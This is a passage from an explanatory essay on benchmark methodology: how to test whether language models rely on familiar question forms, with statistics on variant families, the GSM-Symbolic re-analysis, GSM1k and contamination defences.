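| Mean gap | How much does the usual form help on average? | 10 points |
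| Spread within a family (best variant minus worst) | How much do incidental details matter? | 0, 20, 50 and 100 points |
| Worst variant | How well does the model do on the form that suits it least? | 55% on average |
| Families wholly right | If a user asks all four forms once, how often is every answer right? | 49% on average |

The 49% comes from multiplying the scores in each row. For the apples, 1.0 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 gives 72%, and the other three families give 100%, 26% and 0%.

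The mean gap should be the main measure in a test of familiarity, because ordinary slips lower the scores on originals and variants alike and so cancel out in the difference. But the mean can hide large differences between variants. The gap for the siblings family is only 10 points, although the model always solves one variant and never solves another. GPT-4's average on the Alice problems hid the same pattern.

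Random errors add up, as in Srivastava and colleagues' strict count, so the last two measures fall as the tester adds variants. At 97% accuracy per question, a model gets four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) and 50 in a row only 22% of the time. Similarly, if a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 50 variants and the tester tries each one ten times, the lowest score will almost always be 70% or less. The tester can avoid understating accuracy on the worst variant by using half of the attempts to find that variant and the other half to measure it.

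### Why more variants don't replace more originals

Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 originals right. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07,

or 7 points. If the model then scores 80% on the variants, the 5-point drop is within the noise, even if we knew the score on the variants exactly.

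Writing 50 variants of each original gives 5,000 new questions, but there are still only 100 originals. The variants also aren't independent of one another. A model that solves one version of the egg problem will probably solve the next, so the fiftieth version adds little information. If there are *K* families with *m* variants each, and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two variants in the same family, the variants are worth about

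*Km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With *ρ* = 0.3, the 5,000 variants count as 5,000 / 15.7, or about 318. Adding more can't raise this figure above *K*/*ρ*, which is 333.

Shalyt and colleagues warn that intervals for ASyMOB will be too narrow if they are calculated as if the variants were independent. The benchmark's 35,368 problems come from 100 seeds. With a correlation of 0.3 among variants of the same seed, they would provide about as much information as 331 independent problems.

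The tester can get a more precise estimate by comparing each original with its own variants. For each family, the tester subtracts the share of variants the model got right from its result on the original (1 or 0). The mean gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*K*. Because each comparison stays within a family, differences in difficulty between families no longer matter. In the example, pairing reduces the margin on the gap from 8.0 points to 5.9, which is still larger than a 5-point drop.

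The next table shows the margin for other designs, assuming a true accuracy of 85% on both originals and variants, a correlation of 0.3 between any two questions in a family, and one model answer per question.

| Originals | Variants of each | Total variants | Worth in independent questions | Margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 | 6.4 |
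| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 318 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 332 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,273 | 2.0 |

A set of 5,000 variants gives a margin of error of 5.9 points when the variants come from 100 originals and 2.0 points when they come from 1,000. After writing the first few variants of each original, a tester should therefore add new originals rather than more variants.

### What GSM-Symbolic reported

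Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on the 100 originals and their 50 sets of variants. The models ranged from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. For 21 of them, the score on the originals was above the middle of the 50 scores on the variants, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop from originals to variants was relatively large for Gemma2-9B, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Mathstral-7B, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

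Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Adding clauses to the questions also lowered scores and made them vary more. An irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the higher scores on the originals. They also proposed the much broader hypothesis that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

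Chance can't explain a 65% drop, although that result is about distraction. It's less clear whether chance explains the other results. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its 50 scores on sets of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by smaller spreads than this, with more than 12 points between the best and worst scores for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The variation does show that these models solved some versions of a template and failed others, since a model that solved either all or none of the versions of each template would get 50 identical scores, but it doesn't show that the original questions were special.

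The greater variation on longer questions is also partly a result of lower accuracy. When accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the standard deviation of a score on 100 independent questions rises from 3 percentage points to 5.

A score one standard deviation above the mean isn't rare. A model would score at least that high on the originals about one time in six if they were just another set of fillings. It is more striking that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals, but they all answered the same 100 originals, so these aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence. If the originals happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would do better on them.

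### The re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the 25 models. They left out the four OpenAI models, and one other that they couldn't get to run on their hardware. For each model, they fitted a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for groups of related questions:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

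- "Correct" is the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The regression predicts its log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a right answer.
- "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. Its coefficient is the effect of interest, the change in log odds when the model gets a variant instead of the original.
- "(1|Id)" gives each template its own baseline difficulty. "Id" is the template's number, and an original shares it with its 50 variants. Without this term, the regression would treat all 5,100 answers as independent.

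The effect is easier to read as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it was 0.23. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving a particular original (odds of 4 to 1), it would have a 48% chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.92 to 1).

To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept all the answers for each template drawn. They refitted the regression to this sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates is the confidence interval, which for Phi-2 ran from 0.13 to 0.39. The regression assumes that switching to a variant has the same effect in every template, but resampling templates also captures the uncertainty that arises if the effect varies between them.

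They originally fitted each regression once and used a standard approximation. The two methods led to different conclusions about significance for 14 of the 132 effects tested, so the borderline results depend partly on the method.

Their results also show how closely related the variants are. Phi-2's scores on the 50 sets averaged 39.7%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If its answers had been independent, the standard deviation would have been 4.9. Every set contains one filling of each template, so the shortfall gives an estimate of the correlation between answers to variants of the same template, 1 − (3.4/4.9)² = 0.52. At that correlation, the 5,000 variants provide about as much information as 190 independent questions.

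### What eight significant results mean

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time. The variants lowered the score in all eight. But with 20 tests, about one should reach that threshold by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop was significant.

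Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than Mirzadeh's team implied. But their results don't show that the 12 models without a significant drop had no drop at all. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a typical model. With that standard error, we would expect about six significant results if every model had a true drop of 5 points, and about eight if every model had a true drop of 6 points. The eight they found are therefore compatible with a modest drop in all 20 models.

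A significance threshold can also separate models whose scores fell by almost the same amount. Mathstral-7B's 6.9-point drop was statistically significant, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not. A single regression covering all the models, with terms for template and model, would better test whether variants lower scores in general.

In their re-analysis, Długosz and colleagues also examined a confound, the wider number ranges in GSM-Symbolic, and found that numbers tend to be larger in the variants than in the originals. They measured the shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The value was 0.12, so at some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. They report *p* < 0.001, but the test treats every number as independent, even though the 50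 fillings of a template draw on the same ranges, so the p-value is less informative than the size of the shift.

To control for it, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each question. The original egg problem, with 48, 6 and 5, scores 1.68 + 0.78 + 0.70 = 3.16. A version with 120, 12 and 4 scores 3.76. They then included this total in the regression. The table shows the eight models with significant drops:

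| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma-7B-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
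| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Four effects remain significant, though again only Phi-2's survives the correction for multiple tests. Number size accounts for the significance of the other four, as Długosz and colleagues say, but for only part of their size. On the log scale, it explains about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, two-fifths for Mistral and a fifth for Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B. The effects for the two Gemma models were already close to the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant.

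### How the prompt changed the gap

The original prompt included eight solved problems with step-by-step answers. Długosz and colleagues tried four other versions of it on the eight models. One reworded the solutions, and one set out the given facts and the goal under headings. In the other two, the models were asked to write Python code, which a computer then ran.

For five of the eight models, the gap was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. Gemma-2-9B's gap fell from 7.9 points to 0.8 with the headings. With the headings, Phi-2 still did 17 points worse on the variants, but it did 3.6 points better on them when it wrote simple code. Długosz and colleagues infer that Phi-2's main weakness was arithmetic with larger numbers. They think Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were more likely relying on learned patterns, because their gaps appeared only with the original prompt and number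 size didn't explain them.

Some of these gaps would probably have shrunk anyway, because the researchers retested only the models whose gaps had been significant the first time, and some of those gaps will have been large partly by luck. Retesting all 20 models would have avoided this. Phi-2's gap is harder to dismiss as luck because it was so large and persisted with both of the other prompts in ordinary language.

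All 20 models are open, have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and are now old, so we can learn little from the dispute about what today's best systems can do. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to leading models. Both sides have also somewhat overstated their claims about these 20 models. The data are too limited to establish a drop for most individual models, let alone an inability to reason, but they do suggest that the variants lowered scores slightly across the group, partly because they used larger numbers.

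### Whole families in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses whole families of related questions to measure reliability. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a starting question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Images appear in 79 of the families.

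The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% on whole families. The second figure has a demanding definition. Each model tried every question six times, and from these results Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four attempts picked at random would all be right:

| Right answers out of six | Chance that four picked at random are all right |
|---|---|
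| 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 3 or fewer | 0% |

A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, which gives the probability of getting all 16 answers right. A single mistake in 24 attempts cuts the score from 100% to 33%.

How far accuracy of 97% falls under this measure depends on where the mistakes occur:

| How a model with 97% accuracy makes its mistakes | Score on whole families |
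|---|---|
| Every attempt at every question has a 3% chance of failing | 61% (0.97¹⁶) |
| It always fails 3% of questions, scattered at random among families | 89% (0.97⁴) |
| It always fails every question in 3% of families | 97% |

The top five models made mistakes concentrated on particular questions, so they scored much higher than the roughly 61% they would have scored if their mistakes had been independent from one attempt to the next. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

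To find out whether failures also cluster in families, Kelly and colleagues took each model's average score for four attempts at one question and raised it to the fourth power. This is roughly the expected family score if failures on the questions in a family are independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an expected score of 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, and an actual score of 80.5%. Across the top 12 models, the actual scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the expected ones. A model that fails one question is therefore only slightly more likely to fail the others in the family, whereas a model that lacked the skill the family tests should fail most of them.

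This leaves three possible causes: random slips, some questions being harder than the rest of their family, and sensitivity to the surface. The sometimes-right answers can be explained without sensitivity to the surface. Where models failed consistently, different models tended to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. It was probably harder for models in general, even though reviewers had checked that it followed the same logic as the rest.

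The study can't measure how much familiarity helps, because it has no familiar questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote the starting questions themselves, and the top 12 models scored about the same on them as on the variants. Their "Family Reliability Gap", which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points, is the chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right minus the chance of getting all 16 right, so it doesn't measure the difference between originals and variants. The most direct evidence about familiarity is that in 8% of the wrong answers, according to an AI judge, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

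The scores also can't be used to estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had got it wrong. The questions were also harder for people than the benchmark's name suggests. Four people tried each of the 136 starting questions, and all four were right on only 86 (63%). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts. The comparison is rough, since it sets four different people against repeated attempts by one model, but it probably overstates how well people do, because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four solved.

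Whole-family scores are still useful to someone who needs a model to work every time, and they can separate models whose ordinary scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. But family scores magnify every kind of failure. Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's answers, and this alone lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

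### A plan to fix before testing

A tester who sees the scores first can always find some measure, prompt or subset of questions that shows a gap. It's better to write down the following decisions before running the model:

1. The main measure is the mean gap, with each original compared with its own variants. All other measures are secondary.
2. State the smallest gap that would matter and choose the number of families to match. The formula given earlier for the number of people, 7.84(*s*/*d*)², also works for families, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between originals and variants and *d* is the gap to detect. With *s* = 30 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap takes about 280 families, and a 2-point gap takes about 1,760.
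3. Fix the prompts, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts, and use the same ones for originals and variants. Try at least two prompts on every model and report the results of both.
4. Decide how to score refusals, empty answers and answers that hit a length limit, and count each kind separately.
5. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole families, keeping all the attempts at each question together.
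6. List the differences to control for, such as number size or question length, and report the gap with and without them.
7. If there are several models, choose a correction for multiple tests or plan one joint analysis.
8. Say what would count as no gap, for example a confidence interval that lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. A result that merely fails to reach significance doesn't qualify, because a test with too few families will usually produce one.

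## What a drop in score does and does not show

If a model scores 20 points lower on the variants than on the originals, and the confidence interval rules out chance, the tester still doesn't know what caused the gap. There are at least five possible explanations. The tester can often tell them apart by adding a third set of ordinary, unpublished questions that match the originals in style and difficulty.

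| Explanation | New ordinary questions | Unusual variants | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items: the model has stored the test questions and their answers | Lower than originals | About the same as new ordinary questions | Wrong answers that match the original's answer key |
| Stored patterns: the model recognises a familiar type of question | About the same as originals | Lower | Failures on easy questions that look familiar but break the pattern |
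| Sensitivity to frequency: the model follows the rule but slips more often on rare text | About the same | Lower, and lowest for the rarest text | Common words or numbers in place of rare ones |
| Extra difficulty | About the same | Lower | Similar drops among people who know the rule |
| Misunderstood instructions | About the same | Lower | Failed comprehension checks |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Stored patterns and sensitivity to frequency are the hardest to separate, because both predict a drop only on the unusual variants. A tester can separate them by varying one and holding the other fixed. The "unpuzzles" of Malek and colleagues use ordinary words but break a famous pattern, so they mainly detect reliance on stored patterns. The cipher messages about a boat, a goat and a moat keep the task the same and change only how common the answer is, so they mainly detect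 sensitivity to frequency.

### Comparing three sets of questions

With three sets, the tester can split the gap in two. The first difference, originals minus new ordinary questions, points to leaked items. The second, new ordinary questions minus unusual variants, points to reliance on familiarity. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Originals (%) | New ordinary questions (%) | Unusual variants (%) | First difference | Second difference |
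|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 73 | 70 | 17 | 3 |
| Model B | 90 | 88 | 70 | 2 | 18 |

A test with only originals and variants would show a 20-point gap for both models. But Model A has probably seen the originals. Its real accuracy on ordinary questions is about 73%, and it does nearly as well when they take an unusual form. Model B's 90% is close to its real accuracy on ordinary questions, but the model depends heavily on their usual form. Model B is the better choice for someone who needs ordinary word problems solved.

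The first difference supports this reading only if the new questions are no harder than the originals, and the second only if the variants are no harder than the new questions. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for difficulty by running about 20 other models on both the original questions and a comparison set. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the originals from its score on the comparison set. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, so the curve predicts 37% on the originals. The model actually scores 72% on the originals, so the paper estimates that this score is inflated by 35 points.

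A correction like this can change the conclusion. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) re-analysed the ConStat results, including those for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending for a short text. Rewording the questions lowered scores by about 21 points even for models they treated as clean. The reworded endings were probably harder for every model, so without a correction the drop would look like evidence of a leak.

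However, the correction also removes any weakness that all the models share. If rare wording lowers every model's score by 10 points, the curve attributes those 10 points to difficulty. The correction therefore suits the first difference better than the second, for which the tester needs matched questions or scores from people. Xiao and Cheng's main finding has the same limitation. They found that the ranking of 47 public models barely changed on reworded questions (a correlation of 0.997), which supports the claim in their title that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards. But they compared the models with one another, so they couldn't measure how much contamination had inflated all the scores together.

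A small first difference doesn't rule out stored patterns either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 had the same logical structure as a MuSR question. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions with no counterpart in that data. Such training raises scores on both the originals and new ordinary questions, so its effect appears only in the second difference.

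### GSM1k

The best-known measurement of the first difference comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. Other people then solved each one without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts.

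Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, and then checked the match in three ways:

- People who had to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. This check is weaker, because such old models probably solved few problems in either.

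Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Perhaps the leading models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K, or perhaps their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have taken special care with just one model. Small drops are also to be expected from the leading models because a model that can solve 95% of such problems without having seen them can gain at most 5 points from a leak.

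Leaked items were probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A model based on Mistral had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K questions, assigned them a high probability but had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose the version of their model that scored best on GSM8K. The first difference therefore shows that a published score is inflated, but not necessarily that the questions leaked.

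### Score drops and measures of memorisation

Another approach is to check whether signs that a model recalls an item predict its right answers. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms in eight language tasks and tested four small open models with public training data. OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and from 95% to 83% on agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns.

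They then looked for the cause in the training data. All the models tended to do better on questions whose seven-token sequences were common in that data, with differences of up to 20% on PIQA. Measures of item recall, including whether a model could complete a question from its first half and the probability it assigned to the text, were much less useful. A statistical model that used these measures to predict which questions a language model would get right did about as well as always predicting a right answer. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that the models depend on common wording in a way that tests for verbatim memorisation don't capture.

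The experiment by Ruzzetti and colleagues doesn't fully isolate the effect of common wording, because replacing words automatically can also make a sentence unnatural. They had no control for this like the one White and Arase used in their grammar tests.

Their measures may also miss real leaks. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same text but inserted benchmark questions into one model's data. They chose at random how often each question appeared, from zero to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks, including PIQA. But standard methods for detecting which MMLU questions their largest model had seen once scored only 0.52 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A leak could therefore have helped the models in the synonym study without showing up in the measures of recall.

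Other detection methods can also miss models trained on test questions. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), a method that looks for nearly identical answers across repeated attempts missed small models trained this way, although methods based on probability detected them.

Hubble also shows that a leak can lower the score on a variant. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to. Its questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. Models that had seen one question of a pair did worse on the other question than on questions they had never seen in any form. A tester who makes variants from leaked originals may therefore underestimate what the model can do, so it is safer to make the unusual variants from the new ordinary questions.

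Training on the inserted questions rarely helped the Hubble models answer other questions from the same benchmark, which seems to conflict with the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. The results probably differ because Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked solutions written by a stronger model, which can teach a method, while the Hubble data contained mostly bare questions and answers.

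### A shortcut that a synonym test would miss

A model can also pass a test of variants by using a shortcut that still works on them. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, created one deliberately. They trained OLMo 2 models on facts, such as which country Paris is in, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then changed the wording and measured how often the models still gave the right name. These are the results for the version with 13 billion parameters:

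| Wording | Sentence pattern for this kind of fact (%) | Sentence pattern for another kind of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84 | 50 |

The model had learned to rely on the pattern for each kind of fact. It did much worse when a fact appeared in the pattern for another kind, although the sentence still made sense. It did as well with antonyms, which change the meaning, as with synonyms. A tester who tried only synonyms would find a gap of 1 point and might wrongly conclude that the model had understood the sentences.

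Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in finished models. With synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 69% in patterns they classed as familiar and 36% in the others. They call this result speculative because they don't know what GPT-4o was trained on. They also classed a pattern as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with it, so some difference would appear even if certain patterns were harder rather than less familiar. The training experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that models can learn this shortcut, not how often they do.

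### Rules and associations inside a model

The contrast between following a rule and relying on associations may be too sharp. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the German words for "the". "Der" goes with a masculine subject, as in "der Mann" (the man), and with a feminine noun in the genitive, as in "der Frau" (of the woman). A model that relied only on grammatical rules would treat these as separate cases that happen to share a word.

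In each of six models, small changes to the parameters made the model more likely to replace one article with another in a chosen grammatical setting. The changes were designed to leave other settings alone. In one German model, a change aimed at the feminine genitive raised the probability of "die" in place of "der" by 1.85 percentage points in that setting. The same change raised it by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, which share only the word "der" with the feminine genitive. Across the models, some effects depended on the grammatical setting and others on the word itself.

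Drechsel and colleagues also found that the changes for any pair of articles affected many of the same parameters. This is weaker evidence, because even a model that followed the rules perfectly would need some shared parameters to produce the word "die". The largest of the six models had only about 3 billion parameters, and it showed less spillover from one setting to another. The study suggests that a small model can combine a rule with associations, so a test designed to determine which of the two it uses may not have a simple answer.

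### Why neither result settles whether a model can reason

A model's score can drop and still be high. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but still solved over half of the GSM1k problems. Because those problems were new, it can't have stored their answers, and guessing rarely produces the right number. The invented Model B scores 18 points lower on unusual variants but still solves 70% of them, so the procedure it uses for those works at least partly without the usual form.

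A model may also have an ability that it doesn't fully use. GPT-4, for instance, needed only one worked example to add almost perfectly in base 8.

Similar scores on both sets can mislead just as easily. A shortcut may work on both, as in the synonym test above. A model may also translate a variant back into its familiar form, or its training may have included similar variants. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models trained on reworded test questions showed no drop on the reworded versions. If a model scores close to 100% or no better than chance on both sets, the test can't reveal much of a difference.

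### The case on each side

Some researchers see these gaps as a sign that language models don't reason. They argue that someone who can add doesn't need to know whether the problem is about apples or stamps, so a model whose accuracy depends on such details isn't simply applying a rule. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, but the unpuzzles support it better, because the models failed questions that were easier than the ones they had solved.

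These researchers can also explain why models solve so many new problems. According to the "approximate retrieval" view, which Spiesberger and colleagues mention, some of a model's outputs are combinations of similar training documents. Most new problems may closely resemble something in the trillions of tokens a model is trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. If models work mainly by retrieval, success on new but ordinary problems is weak evidence of reasoning, and only unusual problems can really test it.

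Others think the gaps show graded skill, which is strong on common material and weaker on rare material. People's skill may be graded too, since their scores also fell slightly on the respelled linguistics puzzles of Khouja and colleagues. McCoy and colleagues' explanation of the cipher errors also supports this view, because it predicts that even a solver who applies the right rule will make more mistakes when the answer is rare.

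The gaps are also often smaller in stronger models, as they were on GSM1k. Import AI (2024), a newsletter about AI research, similarly interpreted GSM-Symbolic as evidence that models overfit, but that large models do so less.

The evidence that people also do worse on unusual inputs is weaker than this argument suggests. The drop in people's scores on the respelled puzzles wasn't statistically significant, and people coped well with Lewis and Mitchell's reordered alphabets. Whether people would show the same gap on a given test has to be measured.

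The retrieval view has a different weakness. It can explain almost any success if "similar" is defined broadly enough. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as equivalent to a test problem if it supplies the insight needed to solve it. By that standard, a student who learns a method from a textbook and uses it on an exam is also retrieving. The view is testable only if its supporters say in advance which problems are too different from the training data for retrieval to work. Some results are already hard for it to explain, such as the exact translations into invented languages and the TIS-100 programs that beat every player's speed record.

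Strong models therefore seem better described as having graded skill, meaning that they can apply rules in unfamiliar settings but less reliably than in familiar ones. This view can become too flexible, because it fits a gap of any size between the two settings. Its supporters should predict how quickly accuracy will fall as inputs become rarer, and how much of the loss the model will recover with more time to reason.

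### Wording the conclusion

A tester can avoid much of this dispute by claiming only what the scores support. The claim should include the model, the prompt and the tools allowed, because these can change a score as much as they changed GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck. The table gives suggested wording for the main patterns of results, using invented numbers as examples.

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
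|---|---|---|
| Originals higher; the other two sets about equal | "The published score overstates accuracy on ordinary questions by about 17 points." | "The model memorised the test." |
| Unusual variants lower; difficulty matched and comprehension checks passed | "Accuracy falls from 88% to 70% when the notation is unfamiliar." | "The model cannot reason." |
| Unusual variants lower; comprehension checks failed | "The model often ignored the changed rule, so we don't know whether it could apply it." | "The model cannot do the task in its changed form." |
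| Unusual variants lower; people's scores fall equally | "The variants may be harder, so the drop is not clear evidence of reliance on familiarity." | "The model relies on familiarity as much as people do." |
| All three sets high and about equal | "We found no loss larger than 2 points from these changes." | "The model has learned the rule." |
| All three sets low and about equal | "The model does this task poorly in every form we tried." | "The model does not depend on familiarity." |

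## Keeping the test useful after it is published

A finding such as "accuracy falls from 88% to 70% when the notation is unfamiliar" applies only to the models of its time. If later models train on text full of that notation, the drop will shrink, even if those models would still do worse on notation that is new to them.

### How an unusual input becomes ordinary

Papers print sample questions, and other people copy them. For example, SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, keeps the test itself private but released some samples. Those samples are now on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, under the name *Simple Bench Public*. Kelly and colleagues made only part of Humanity's First Exam public, but even part of a test shows what the rest is like.

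Developers can also write practice material that resembles a test. They may have a legitimate reason, because it is reasonable to fix a published weakness, and a template lets them produce as many practice questions as they want. The template then becomes another familiar pattern, as it did for the small model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on their Alice problems.

A model that scores higher after training on the kind of input a test uses may still have gained a real skill. For example, a model trained on a million sums in base 9 has probably learned to add in base 9. But base 9 is no longer unusual for that model, so its score isn't evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar base.

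### Five defences

| Defence | Protects against stored items? | Protects against learned patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the questions private | Yes, until they leak | No, if public samples show the style |
| Draw fresh questions from a generator | Yes | No |
| Hold back whole templates | Yes | Partly: the templates are new, but the kind of change is not |
| Use a new kind of change each round | Yes | Yes, for that round |
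| Add a canary string | Only if developers filter for it | No |

Keeping test questions private hides their faults. Critics noticed that some river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study were impossible to solve because they could see the puzzles. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

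Fresh questions can come from people as well as from a program. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-LCB* that LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding new contest problems and filters them by release date. A tester can then limit a model's score to problems released after its training data ends. This leaves the fewest questions for the newest models, and one month's problems may be harder than another's. A generator can keep producing new questions, but a tester who publishes it gives developers an unlimited supply for practice.

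Holding back templates makes the results less precise. Suppose a tester has 300 templates and keeps a random half secret. If a model's accuracy is 85% and the correlation between its answers to two fillings of a template is 0.3, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the halves is at least 4.4 points, however many fillings the tester uses. The secret half also shrinks whenever the tester publishes some of it.

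Introducing a new kind of change protects best against patterns that models have learned from earlier versions of the test, but it takes the most work. The tester has to write a new specification, check the answers and match the difficulty again. Scores from different rounds also aren't directly comparable, although testers can roughly compare them by running the same older model on both rounds.

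A canary string is a long random string that the tester puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but the search misses any question that someone has retyped without it. The string can also reveal a leak, because a model that completes it from its first half must have seen it in training. However, the model may have seen it on a page about the test and not in the test itself.

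A tester who combines these defences can also find out which part of a test has worn out. Here are invented scores for two models on four sets of questions:

| Questions | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 70 | 96 |
| Fresh fillings of published templates | 70 | 92 |
| Templates held back | 70 | 80 |
| A new kind of change | 70 | 76 |

If the four sets are equally hard, about 4 points of the newer model's 26-point gain on the published questions come from stored questions, 12 from familiarity with the published templates and 4 from practice at that kind of change. Only the remaining 6 points carry over to a new kind of change. A tester who used only fresh fillings would report a 22-point improvement.

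### Subjects that nobody would train on

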